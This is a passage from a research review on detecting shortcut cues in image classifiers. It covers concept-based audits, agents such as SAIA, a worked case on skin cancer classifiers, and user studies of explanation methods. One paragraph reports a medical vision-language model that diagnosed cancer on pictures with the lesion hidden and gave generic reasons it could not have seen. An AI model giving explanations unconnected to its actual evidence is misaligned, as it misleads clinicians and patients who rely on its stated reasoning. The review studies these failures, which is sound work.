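The paper emphasises how the weights move, but the score uses only their final values. "Firemen" was probably close to "fire truck" in CLIP before any training, so a high score does not show that training created the link. Subtracting the starting similarity would help to separate links that already existed from those that training created. The second term is also lenient, because a phrase that resembles every class but one can still score well.

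Păduraru and colleagues used an image generator to check some of the findings on ImageNet. They made 1,000 pictures for each prompt and inspected them to make sure they showed the right things.

| Prompt | Right class | Class suggested by the added concept |
|---|---|---|
| A peafowl | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Firemen and a peafowl | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| A Bernese mountain dog | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Shrimp and pasta near a Bernese mountain dog | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |

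The peafowl result is striking because the classifier nearly always chose a fire truck that was not there. The dog result is less clear because the classifier chose some third class in about half of the pictures, so the plate of food may have drawn attention away from the dog. Other networks trained on ImageNet also did worse on these pictures. ResNet-50 recognised the peafowl in 30.1% of the pictures with firemen, and Swin-B, a newer network, did so in 81.5%. A control such as "plumbers and a peafowl" would show how much of the drop comes from having any people in the picture.

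BEE's main advantage over Bias-to-Text is that it needs no pictures that break the pattern. To test this, Păduraru and colleagues removed all such pictures from the training data and penalised the classifier for favouring one class over another on BEE's concepts. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% with randomly chosen concepts. On CelebA it rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%, so naming a bias correctly does not guarantee that a developer can remove it.

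### Asking how the model would correct its mistakes

CUBIC and BEE depend on a model that puts words and pictures in the same space. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for ordinary image classifiers. It needs labelled test pictures, including some that the classifier gets wrong, but no list of concepts and no labels for gender or background.

Researchers first cut the pictures that the classifier assigns to a class into patches and run the patches through the network. An algorithm then looks for a small set of concept vectors, ten per class for Waterbirds, that can be added in different amounts to approximate each patch's activations. No amount can be negative, so a concept is either present to some degree or absent. One vector might stand for feathers and another for sea.

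Next, for each misclassified picture, the method moves the activations a set distance in the direction that most quickly reduces the error, and checks which concepts appear or disappear. When the classifier misses a waterbird, the bird's features should already be present, so if the correction adds sea, the classifier was probably relying on sea. In that case, correcting a landbird mistaken for a waterbird should remove sea.

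Suppose the classifier misses 100 waterbirds, and the sea concept is present in 20 of them before the correction and 80 after it, a net gain of 0.6. Among 50 landbirds that it mistook for waterbirds, the concept is present in 40 before and 10 after, a net loss of 0.6. The bias score is the average of the two, 0.6. Vitry and colleagues treat anything above 0.55 as a likely bias, a threshold they chose using cases where they knew the answer.

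The reasoning can go wrong when the bird is hard to see. If reeds hide most of a duck, the best correction may be to add feathers, and a good cue would then look like a bias. Vitry and colleagues expect this pattern to be weaker for real features. It was weaker on Waterbirds, where the concepts above the threshold were mostly background.

CelebA was harder. The concepts the method flagged had an average correlation of only 0.16 with gender, compared with 0.12 for the others, and none reached 0.4. The clearest concept for "blond" seemed to represent the shape and length of the hair. Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender is spread across the face, so a method that works with patches cannot capture it as a single direction. The network may still have a direction for gender, and a CAV made from whole faces might find it.

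Removing the flagged concepts from the activations raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA, without retraining. Removing random concepts gave 43.7% and 45.4%. The CelebA control varied so much between runs (±17.9 points) that the gain there could be due to chance. But the gain would make sense if hair length served as a proxy for gender, as it seemed to in Jung and colleagues' edits of the same faces.

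### Counting labels

A more direct approach is to have people write down what is in each picture and then look for patterns. In a method called SECA, Balayn and colleagues have crowd workers describe what they see in the regions that a saliency map marks, using a noun and, where useful, an adjective, such as "orange stripe". This produces a table with a row for each picture and a column for each concept.

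A tester can then use ordinary statistics to study combinations of concepts, which single CAVs handle badly. If 50 pictures have both a cross and a flashing light in the marked regions, and the classifier calls 48 of them ambulances, the rule "cross and light, therefore ambulance" holds for 96% of those pictures. The tester can also check pictures with a light but no cross, or use a program to search for the rules that best predict the classifier's labels.

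People can name things that a fixed list would leave out, and they notice details. An automatic tool labelled a whole ambulance as a bus when Balayn and colleagues were designing SECA in 2021. But SECA relies on workers' descriptions of saliency maps, so it inherits the maps' weaknesses, and a worker may write "brown coat" when the network responded to texture. A rule that predicts the classifier's answers is also only a correlation, so the tester should edit the suspected cue, such as the cross on an ambulance, out of some pictures and see whether the answer changes.

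Models that describe pictures have since improved, and *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses one in place of the workers. The model lists keywords for every training picture, and a program then picks one keyword per class. The program considers only keywords that make the class more likely than it is overall, and picks the one with the highest mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether the keyword applies reduces uncertainty about the class.

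In a hypothetical set of 100 faces, half young and half old, the keyword "woman" applies to 45 young faces and 5 old ones, while "snow" applies to a single young face. "Snow" therefore predicts youth perfectly when it applies, but it barely helps classify the other 99 pictures. Without any keyword, the uncertainty about whether a face is young or old is 1 bit. Knowing whether "woman" applies removes 0.53 bits, and knowing whether "snow" applies removes about 0.01.

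On real faces where gender and age always went together, the two steps produced "woman" for young and "man" for old. The first step alone produced "snacks" and "brazil". On Waterbirds, the two steps produced "water" and "forest". Seo and colleagues then use an image editor to make training pictures that break the pattern, such as pictures of young men.

This procedure examines only the training data, not a trained classifier, so it can report a link that the classifier did not learn. It also reports a bias for every class that has a keyword passing the first step, including classes with no bias, so the size of the mutual information matters more than a first-place ranking.

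### An agent that runs its own experiments

The methods above list possible biases but don't test them. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (October 2025) describes an agent, SAIA, that does both. SAIA runs on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and needs only the score a classifier gives each picture.

For a class such as "teddy bear", SAIA looks at the pictures the classifier scores highest and lists possible explanations. It then writes short programs that generate new pictures or edit existing ones, and compares the classifier's scores. After several experiments, it might conclude that the classifier gives higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings.

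To check the conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten for pictures that should score low. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA gets the results back and starts again. In the teddy bear case, all twenty prompts included a teddy bear. The highest scores went to pictures of a child playing with the bear, so SAIA revised its explanation. Most runs end after two to four rounds. Ten rounds cost about $3 and take 10 to 20 minutes each.

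The researchers built 130 artificial classifiers with known biases of 18 types. Each combines an object detector with a second detector for some attribute, and lowers the score if the attribute is missing. A "bird" classifier, for example, might give full scores only to birds on a beach. The researchers deliberately made some biases unusual, so that one apron detector gave higher scores to aprons worn by men.

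The researchers measured how often SAIA's description correctly predicted whether a new picture would score high or low. Its accuracy improved over the rounds and ended above that of three simpler methods, including MAIA, an earlier agent that runs experiments but does not check its conclusion. The measure favours SAIA somewhat, because it is nearly the same as the check SAIA uses to decide when to stop.

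A second comparison avoids that problem. GPT-4 read the true description of each bias and chose which of two candidate descriptions was closer to it. For strong biases, it chose SAIA's description over another method's 59% to 62% of the time, a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no difference.

Ten further classifiers had two biases each. Five of them required both attributes, such as a wooden bench and a beach, and SAIA found both in four of the five. For the other five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one, probably because it stopped after finding the first. MAIA never found both.

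On real models, SAIA reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom and that YOLOv8, a detector for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. Nobody knows the true answers for these models. The artificial classifiers in the benchmark used one or two clear cues, whereas a real network probably combines many weak ones, so the benchmark may overstate how well SAIA works in practice. But SAIA used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model, and an agent built on a current one might do considerably better.

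SAIA's experiments also depend on the image generator and editor, which may change more than the instructions specify. The agent tends to look for expected biases. It did worse on detectors with biases that run against stereotype, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to men, than on detectors with stereotypical ones. This is a drawback in a tool meant to find unexpected biases.

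### Deciding which cues are legitimate

All these searches can return legitimate cues along with shortcuts. A classifier that detects glasses should respond to "spectacles", so that word will rank near the top of CUBIC's list. "Blonde hair" may also rank there if most of the people with glasses in the training data were blond.

Méndez and colleagues use a language model, BART-Large-MNLI, to classify each concept as related or unrelated to glasses. They drop the related concepts, because those are proper evidence, and report the rest as biases.

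This filter treats a cue as legitimate if its name is related to the class name, and as illegitimate otherwise. Firemen are closely related to fire trucks, so the filter might well discard the most striking of BEE's findings. It can also flag legitimate cues, for example if the language model classifies "female" as unrelated to tumours, although a patient's sex is evidence about breast cancer. The language model may also have the bias the tester is looking for. If it associates aprons with women, it could classify "woman" as related to "apron", and the filter would then discard the link that TCAV found in GoogLeNet.

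BEE, by Păduraru and colleagues, has a narrower filter. It uses a language model and WordNet, a dictionary of how words relate, to remove phrases that name a class or a kind of it. This keeps "firemen", but it also keeps some legitimate evidence of the class. The list for waterbirds includes "swimming", and the list for "not blond" includes "dark", which may simply describe the hair. BiasEdit removes only the class name, so it might report stripes as a bias for zebras.

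Kim and colleagues let the user decide whether a cue is acceptable, and SAIA's developers say that it should report what a model relies on without judging it. This seems right, because the same cue can be acceptable in one setting but not another. A lake in the background is useful evidence for a birdwatching app, whose users photograph birds in their habitats, but not for a rescue centre that photographs every bird on the same table.

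A language model can still save work by sorting a long list of cues, provided the tester can see what it removed. A reviewer can reject a wrongly kept cue such as "spectacles" in a few seconds, but nobody may ever test for "firemen" if the model wrongly deletes it. The tester should also write down what counts as proper evidence before seeing the list, since almost any cue can seem reasonable afterwards. The practical test for a doubtful cue such as "swimming" is to find pictures where the cue and the class don't appear together, such as a duck in a car park, and see whether the classifier still gets them right.

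## A worked case: classifiers for skin cancer

Skin cancer classifiers are a good case for trying the whole procedure, because dermatologists have written down the cues they use and researchers know many of the shortcuts in the photographs. The usual task is to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless moles and other lesions that resemble it.

### The written criteria and the known shortcuts

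The best-known guide is the ABCDE rule, which stands for asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. A lesion is more suspicious if its halves don't match, its edge is ragged, it has several colours, it is large, or it has changed over time. A single photograph cannot show change, so a classifier given only one can use at most the first four.

Dermatologists also have a seven-point checklist for pictures taken through a dermatoscope, an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. The checklist covers finer signs such as irregular streaks, a bluish-white veil and an atypical pigment network (a mesh of brown lines). Dermatologists add up the signs and diagnose melanoma if the total passes a threshold.

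Most research uses pictures from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), many of which show more than skin. *CAMEO* (2026) explains that doctors put a ruler beside the lesions that worry them, so a ruler can predict cancer whatever the lesion looks like. Coloured bandages appear more often in one class than in the other, which makes them an easy shortcut, according to *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025). Other pictures have hairs, air bubbles, or dark corners left by the round lens.

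Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, cite a classifier that reached an AUROC of 0.73 on pictures in which the lesion was completely covered. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes a skin cancer system approved for sale in Europe that also relied partly on a cue other than the lesion, the violet ink surgeons use to mark skin. Investigators discovered this by comparing the system's output before and after they applied the ink to real skin.

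The colour of the surrounding skin carries some information because melanoma is more common in people with light skin, although *CAMEO* treats it as a shortcut with no diagnostic value. But a classifier that relies on skin colour could miss melanomas on dark skin, much as a model that relies on sex could miss breast cancer in men.

### An audit with CAVs

Yan and colleagues first looked for unwanted cues without listing candidates in advance. They trained a ResNet50 on ISIC pictures from 2019 and 2020, made Grad-CAM heat maps for a sample of them, and used a computer to group the maps and pictures together. A person then named the groups. This method is a refined version of the one that exposed the padding around aeroplanes. The network often predicted melanoma from dark corners, dark borders, hairs or air pockets, and often predicted a benign lesion from dark borders or rulers. These patterns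 could not be detected from its AUROC of 0.86 on test pictures.

Next they made CAVs for these five artefacts and for 12 clinical concepts, such as regular streaks, irregular streaks and the bluish-white veil. The clinical examples came from Derm7pt, a collection of 1,011 expert-labelled dermatoscope pictures. For each CAV, they trained a linear support vector machine on 70 pictures with the concept and 70 without. These classifiers recognised every artefact with 100% accuracy, but the clinical concepts with only 62.5% to 77.5%.

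They used the CAVs to build a classifier they could correct. For each picture, they measured how far the activations pointed along each of the 17 CAVs, and a small new network made the diagnosis from those 17 numbers. A user could then forbid a concept by adding a penalty during training:

penalty = λ × (rate at which the output changes with the concept's number)²

If the output rises by 2 for each unit of "dark corners", the penalty is 4λ. Yan and colleagues set λ to 2,000, so training pushes that rate close to zero.

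To test this, they assembled ConfDerm, a collection of 3,576 real pictures in five sets. In each set, every training picture of one class had the same artefact, but in the test pictures the artefact was no longer tied to that class.

| Class and its artefact in training | Ordinary network | After forbidding the artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, dark corners | 60.9% | 83.2% |
| Benign, hairs | 64.3% | 74.9% |
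| Benign, dark borders | 72.1% | 75.9% |
| Benign, rulers | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Melanoma, air pockets | 60.6% | 62.2% |

The dark corners had the largest effect. Accuracy on melanomas rose from 23.48% to 84.95%. The two classes were the same size, so the overall figures imply that accuracy on benign lesions fell from about 98% to about 81%. The ordinary network had classified nearly every image without dark corners as benign. The gain for rulers is smaller than the variation between runs (more than 6 points), so it may be due to chance.

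Yan and colleagues suggest that dark corners may be the main artefact limiting the accuracy of skin cancer diagnosis. Their experiment cannot show this, because they made the link between dark corners and melanoma perfect, and in ordinary collections it is not. They also applied the method to skin colour by forbidding the concept "dark skin". AUROC on dark-skinned patients rose from 0.58 to 0.60, but results varied by almost 0.02 between runs, and a classifier with an AUROC of 0.60 would still be of little use to those patients.

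### Re-testing the concepts

The audit gives good evidence about the artefacts, but its findings about clinical concepts depend on CAVs that often failed to detect those concepts. *Explaining Explainability* therefore re-examined this use of CAVs. ConfDerm was not publicly available, so the researchers trained a new ResNet50 on ISIC 2019, where it reached an AUROC of 0.91. They tested the same 12 clinical concepts, plus dark corners, dark borders and rulers, which they labelled by hand. Unlike Yan and colleagues, they also computed TCAV scores and used several layers.

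With random pictures as negatives, the linear classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers then used negatives that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, such as lesions with no streaks. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, still below the 80% to 90% for the artefacts.

The new negatives also changed what the CAVs meant. Concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar CAVs. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 to the CAV for "irregular vascular structures" and of zero or less to the CAV for every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

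A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one activation shows whether a lesion has streaks and another whether they are irregular. Irregular streaks average (1, 0.5), regular ones (1, −0.5), and lesions without streaks (0, 0). Each CAV is the concept's mean minus the mean of the negatives. If the negatives have no streaks, the CAVs are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and their cosine similarity is 0.6 because both include the presence of streaks. If the negatives are a random mixture that averages (0.5, 0), the CAVs are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and their similarity is 0.

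This kind of entanglement can make a TCAV score impossible to interpret. If streaks of any kind raise a network's melanoma logit, both CAVs from the first set of negatives get a score of 1. A tester who looked only at "irregular streaks" would wrongly conclude that the network had learned the dermatologists' distinction.

The researchers rejected all the clinical scores because one set of CAVs could barely detect the concepts and the other did not seem to represent them. Without these checks, they could have reported that the classifier worked much like a dermatologist, since irregular and atypical features scored high for melanoma, many of the clinical scores agreed across layers, and the scores for artefacts were often not significant.

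The similarity of 0.11 and the low accuracy are together enough reason not to trust the scores. The similarity is weak evidence on its own, and the CAVs for regular and irregular vessels should overlap somewhat because both involve vessels. A relative CAV, trained on irregular against regular streaks, would test the distinction better.

The artefact CAVs were more believable. In early layers, the one for dark corners depended mostly on the corners of the picture, as it should. The one for dark borders depended mostly on the top edge, so the researchers flipped the example pictures at random, which improved accuracy and gave significant results at more layers. They still found only weak evidence that the network used dark corners. Rulers counted towards melanoma at one layer and against it at a later one, and the linear classifiers were almost equally accurate at both, so the researchers drew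 no conclusion about rulers.

### Having dermatologists describe the changes

DeGrave decided against TCAV because of doubts about its validity, including whether a single direction can represent a concept well. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used counterfactual images instead. They audited five classifiers:

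- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier with a later version approved for use in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two phone apps
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 competition

For each classifier, the researchers trained one image generator on dermatoscope pictures and another on ordinary photographs. Each generator turned a picture into two versions, one that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant, and was trained to change only what affected the classifier's output. Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, then compared the versions without knowing which was which. They said which looked more like melanoma and described the differences, at first in their own words and later mostly by choosing from a list built from those descriptions.

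The audit used 100 dermatoscope pictures and 92 ordinary photographs, which made 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Dermatologists took about half an hour to judge 20 pairs, so each would need around 24 hours to judge them all.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and it nearly always counted towards melanoma, as it does for dermatologists. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope pictures, which its training data did not include. All five classifiers also responded to the number of colours. Three used atypical pigment networks, and some, most clearly SIIM-ISIC, used the bluish-white veil.

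The unwanted cues, which included a pink tint, hair, brown spots and skin texture, were mostly in the surrounding skin or the lighting. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin made the classifiers more likely to predict melanoma, especially SIIM-ISIC, which had been trained only on light skin. The generated pictures could not show whether the cause was skin colour or dim lighting.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the pink tint separately by using a formula to shift the colours of 20,260 ISIC pictures. Making a picture pinker made DeepDerm's score more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as the generated pairs had suggested. This is the most convincing result in the audit because it does not depend on the generator. The researchers had no reliable way to change most of the other cues one at a time.

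How often dermatologists notice a difference is also a poor measure of how much it affects the classifier. Pigment may be easy for a generator to change, and people may overlook a subtle change that has a large effect. Some of the classifier's response to pigment may also be unrelated to melanoma, as in Rahman and colleagues' networks trained on shuffled labels. Auditing a few such networks would show how much.

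A classifier can rely on the same cues as people and still be wrong. In one case, Scanoma classified a benign lesion as malignant, partly because of its dark colour and atypical pigment network. The dermatologists on the research team said they would have wanted a biopsy too.

### Searching the network unit by unit

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, replace the dermatologist with a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. For each unit in a layer, their method collects the picture patches that activate it most, runs them through CLIP and averages the resulting vectors. The tester can then search for a concept in words:

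match = similarity of the unit to "ruler" − similarity of the unit to an empty description

If the similarities are 0.30 and 0.18, the match is 0.12. A second method, related to the one that exposed the copyright tag in the horse images, estimates how much each unit contributed to a prediction. A person inspects the units that match neither the accepted concepts nor the suspected shortcuts, so the search can also find cues nobody listed.

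They applied this to a VGG-16 trained on ISIC pictures to separate melanoma from everything else. Their accepted concepts followed the ABCDE rule, with a crusty surface as a loose substitute for "evolving". They found units for the bluish-white veil, irregular streaks and regular borders, but also for rulers, blue bandages and red skin. Red skin and bandages counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while rulers mattered slightly more for melanoma.

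Dreyer and colleagues then tried two separate repairs: switching off 40 of the layer's 512 units, and retraining the network on pictures with artefacts added at random. Both slightly raised accuracy on clean pictures, for melanoma from 71.4% to 72.8%. But with the units switched off, adding a red tint still cut accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts.

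That result also raises doubts about the labels. If red skin counts towards "not melanoma", a red tint should not make the network call more harmless lesions melanoma. Possibly this happened because the tint also reddened the lesion, which the network may treat differently from red skin around it. Either way, finding a unit that matches "red skin" did not show how redness would affect the diagnosis.

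### Where the audits agree and clash

| Audit | Classifiers | Source of expertise | Human cues | Unwanted cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | One ResNet50 | Expert labels on concept pictures | Unclear | Dark corners and borders, rulers, hairs, air pockets |
| *Explaining Explainability* | One ResNet50 | Expert labels on concept pictures | Scores rejected | Dark corners (weak evidence), rulers unclear |
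| DeGrave and colleagues | Five | Two dermatologists | Dark pigment, several colours, pigment network, bluish-white veil | Pink tint, hair, brown spots, skin texture |
| Dreyer and colleagues | One VGG-16 | Written criteria and CLIP | Bluish-white veil, irregular streaks, regular borders | Red skin, bandages, rulers |

The three original audits all found that classifiers use cues outside the lesion. The two that could also test for human cues found that classifiers use some of those as well, so the classifiers' cues partly overlap with dermatologists' and are not limited to artifacts such as rulers.

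The studies found opposite directions for some effects. Yan and colleagues found that rulers pointed towards benign lesions, while Dreyer and colleagues found that they pointed slightly towards melanoma. Hair pointed towards melanoma in the first audit, but usually towards benign lesions in DeGrave and colleagues' dermatoscope pictures. These results can all be right, because the networks and training pictures differed. DeGrave and colleagues found that a pink tint had opposite effects on different classifiers, even when they used the same pictures and method for all of them.

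Some of the disagreement probably arises because the methods can detect different features. DeGrave and colleagues say their method reveals little about features that are rare in the test pictures, such as patches, so the fact that bandages aren't on their list is not evidence that the five classifiers ignore them. Grouping heat maps works well for finding dark corners, but would probably miss a pink tint that covers the whole picture.

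### Models that also read and write text

General vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, can fail in another way. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) reports a test in which researchers hid the lesion in 200 pictures and checked whether a model would decline to give a diagnosis. In 88% of cases it instead diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The covered-lesion test that Yan and colleagues cite showed that a classifier could learn from the surroundings, but this model seems to have given a default answer, so removing rulers and ink from the pictures would not help.

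The model also gave generic reasons for its diagnosis when there was no lesion to see, so its written explanation is poor evidence of which cues it used. To fix this, the researchers make the model describe the lesion before it decides. In their examples, heat maps then focused more on the lesion, but a better test would be whether this step makes the model decline to diagnose more often when the lesion is hidden.

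Janizek and colleagues designed a test for such models that requires only the probability a model assigns to "malignant". They add four purple dots to artificial pictures of light and dark skin, to imitate a doctor's pen marks, and measure the average change in the logarithm of that probability. They use identical dots on both skin types to see whether the marks have a larger effect on one of them. A second test places patches of skin on pictures of faces, because a visible face should not affect the diagnosis.

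### What a hospital could conclude

A hospital cannot use these audits to determine whether a product it wants to buy is safe, because the cues varied from one classifier to the next and most of the networks are old designs. In a study of 1,117 cases and 652 physicians, every group of physicians did better than a first-generation convolutional network, according to HealthDay's *Performance of AI Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*. ReachMD's *Limits of AI for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Real-World Settings* (2026) reports that a modern model matched physicians with three to ten years' experience, but dermatologists with more than ten years' experience outperformed it. The newer model may well use different cues, but its higher accuracy does not show which ones.

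The hospital should therefore test the exact version it plans to use, on its own patients. Staff can test for the known shortcuts without CAVs or an image generator by photographing the same lesion with and without a ruler, before and after marking it with ink, and under two kinds of light. They should also take two ordinary photographs in a row, because some diagnoses may change between those too. If 3% of diagnoses change between ordinary photographs and 12% change when a ruler is added, the ruler is affecting the diagnoses.

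If the product fails testing, the hospital can keep rulers and ink out of the photographs and standardise the lighting while the developer retrains the model. Skin colour will still vary between patients, so the hospital also needs to count missed melanomas separately for light and dark skin. It may have to pool cases with other hospitals to do this, because one hospital may see very few melanomas on dark skin.

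## Whether the tests help people catch a biased model

Hospital staff who photograph a mole with and without a ruler already suspect that the model relies on the ruler, but a developer who has to approve a finished model may not suspect anything. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether TCAV and two other kinds of explanation help people catch a biased model in each situation, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Been Kim, the lead developer of TCAV, was one of the researchers.

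### Planting a shortcut

The researchers used three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten dog breeds apart. In each task they added a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, a tag reading "MGH" marked the children who had not reached puberty.

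A planted shortcut is only useful for a test if the model has learned it. To check, the researchers took pictures without the signal that the model did not assign to the shortcut's class, added the signal, and ran the model again:

spurious score = share of these pictures that the model now assigns to the shortcut's class

If pasting the tag onto 200 X-rays changes the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 of them, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. A real model may well fall between these extremes.

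They then compared the explanations of faulty and normal models in three ways:

- Known shortcut: does a faulty model's explanation point to the signal when the signal is in the picture?
- Unknown shortcut: do faulty and normal models get different explanations for pictures without the signal? If not, a developer who has only ordinary pictures gets no warning.
- False alarm: does a normal model's explanation also point to the signal?

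For heat maps, they measured how alike two images look, where 1 means identical. For TCAV, they used a significance test to compare the scores for a list of concepts. The list for the hand X-rays had the planted signals and six parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist.

### A shortcut missing from the list

The heat maps for the hand X-rays matched the ideal map fairly well when the shortcut was the tag (0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method) but poorly when it was the blur (0.13 to 0.21). They also tended to mark the tag in models that ignored it (0.46 to 0.61), so a marked tag is weak evidence that a model relies on it.

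TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they were on its list of concepts, but it missed the blur even when the blur was listed. When the researchers compared only the ordinary concepts, they found no significant difference between faulty and normal models for any of the three signals.

The last of these results follows almost directly from the method. A TCAV score for "wrist" measures the effect of the wrist, and it need not change when a model also learns to use a tag. The failure on the blur is more worrying because the tester had the right concept and example pictures of it. Checking whether the linear classifier could recognise blur would help show whether the CAV or the score caused the failure.

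Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than heat maps, but this is hard to reconcile with their own definitions. They count similarity between normal and faulty models as a sign of false alarms, and they report no significant difference between TCAV and heat maps on this measure.

ACE, the early method that searches for concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments, didn't solve the problem either. It separated the tag from its surroundings in only 25% of the examples tested, and its segmentation did not work for the stripes or the blur.

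### What 200 people recommended

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told only half of the groups about the possible shortcuts. Some participants saw no explanation, while the others saw TCAV scores, heat maps from a method called SmoothGrad, or the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median answers.

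| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who knew about the possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. People who knew about the shortcuts but saw heat maps did not reject it, which favours TCAV and agrees with the poor results of the saliency map study in the TCAV paper.

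None of the uninformed people clearly rejected the faulty model. The explanations were still of some use to them, since with TCAV or heat maps they rated the faulty model a point lower than the normal one. But a one-point difference may not mean much, because informed people who saw no explanation rated the faulty model a point higher, with little to base that on.

Not all the participants were people who would approve models, either. Thirty were machine learning researchers and 21 were practitioners, but 52 had no familiarity with the field. A recommendation is also an indirect measure of whether someone has noticed a shortcut. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

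The study is several years old, and its uninformed participants relied on a list of concepts that someone else had written. A tester today could first use captions, class weights or an AI agent to generate a list, which might well include "hospital tag". That would turn an unknown shortcut into a suspected one, which is the case where TCAV helped. But a person would still have to notice the tag among many harmless suggestions and recognize it as a problem. Repeating the experiment with such a list would show how often people do that.

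Once someone suspects that a model relies on a tag, the spurious score is a better test than any of the explanations. It requires only a program that pastes tags onto pictures, and it directly measures how many of the model's decisions change.

### Whether the explanations contain a warning that people miss

People may fail to find a shortcut because the explanation contains no trace of it, or because they cannot see the trace. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, separated these possibilities by replacing the person with a trained classifier. The classifier receives one explanation and decides whether a faulty or a normal model produced it. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and 50% means it did no better than chance.

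The researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks for each of three shortcuts, using two collections of pictures of simple shapes. The shortcuts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole picture. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and then judged those of the remaining 30 of each kind.

With heat maps, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and at least 98% of the time on three-dimensional ones. With influential training pictures, it was right 68% to 89% of the time. With concept extraction, which predicts the concepts a picture contains from the network's activations, it was right 57% to 74% of the time, the lowest accuracy in five of the six comparisons.

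Most surprisingly, on the three-dimensional shapes, the faulty networks could be identified at least 98% of the time from heat maps for pictures that did not contain the shortcut and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the fault in these heat maps.

This fits the earlier study, in which three of the four heat map methods produced maps for faulty and normal models with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 on hand X-rays without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues would call that similarity weak. Two normal networks might differ just as much, so those figures are not much evidence on their own. The trained classifier is better evidence because it had to recognise networks that were not in its training data.

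So some explanations do contain signs that a model is faulty, but this only partly answers the objection. The classifier learned from 70 networks with the same shortcut it later had to detect. Anyone who can train those networks already knows the shortcut, and could test for it by pasting it onto some pictures instead. A fairer test of *unknown* shortcuts would train the classifier on networks that rely on squares and stripes, then test it on networks that rely on noise. If it still worked, developers could have a general way to detect faulty models, even if it did not identify the fault.

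The poor result for concepts is also weak evidence about TCAV, because concept extraction shows what a network encodes, while TCAV tries to measure what the network uses.

### Measuring how biased a model is

Developers often need to know both whether a model is biased and by how much. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, trained five versions of a network to tell doctors from nurses. Across the versions, they varied the share of men from 100% to 0% among the doctors and from 0% to 100% among the nurses. They measured unfairness as the difference in accuracy between men and women, averaged over the two occupations.

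The researchers examined 200 Grad-CAM heat maps per network by hand and counted those that highlighted a feature linked to gender, such as the face or hair. For TCAV, they collected 100 pictures of men and 100 of women, and measured the difference between the two concepts' scores.

| Men among the doctors in training | Accuracy gap, in points | Heat maps on a gendered feature | Gap between TCAV scores, in points |
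|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 19% | 44.0 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 20% | 37.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 16% | 6.5 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 18% | 32.5 |
| 0% | 25.9 | 19% | 34.5 |

The share of heat maps that highlight gendered features hardly changes. Tong and Kagal got closer to the true pattern by counting, separately for men and women, how often such a map came with a wrong answer. But this requires knowing each person's gender and occupation, and anyone with that information can calculate the accuracy gap directly.

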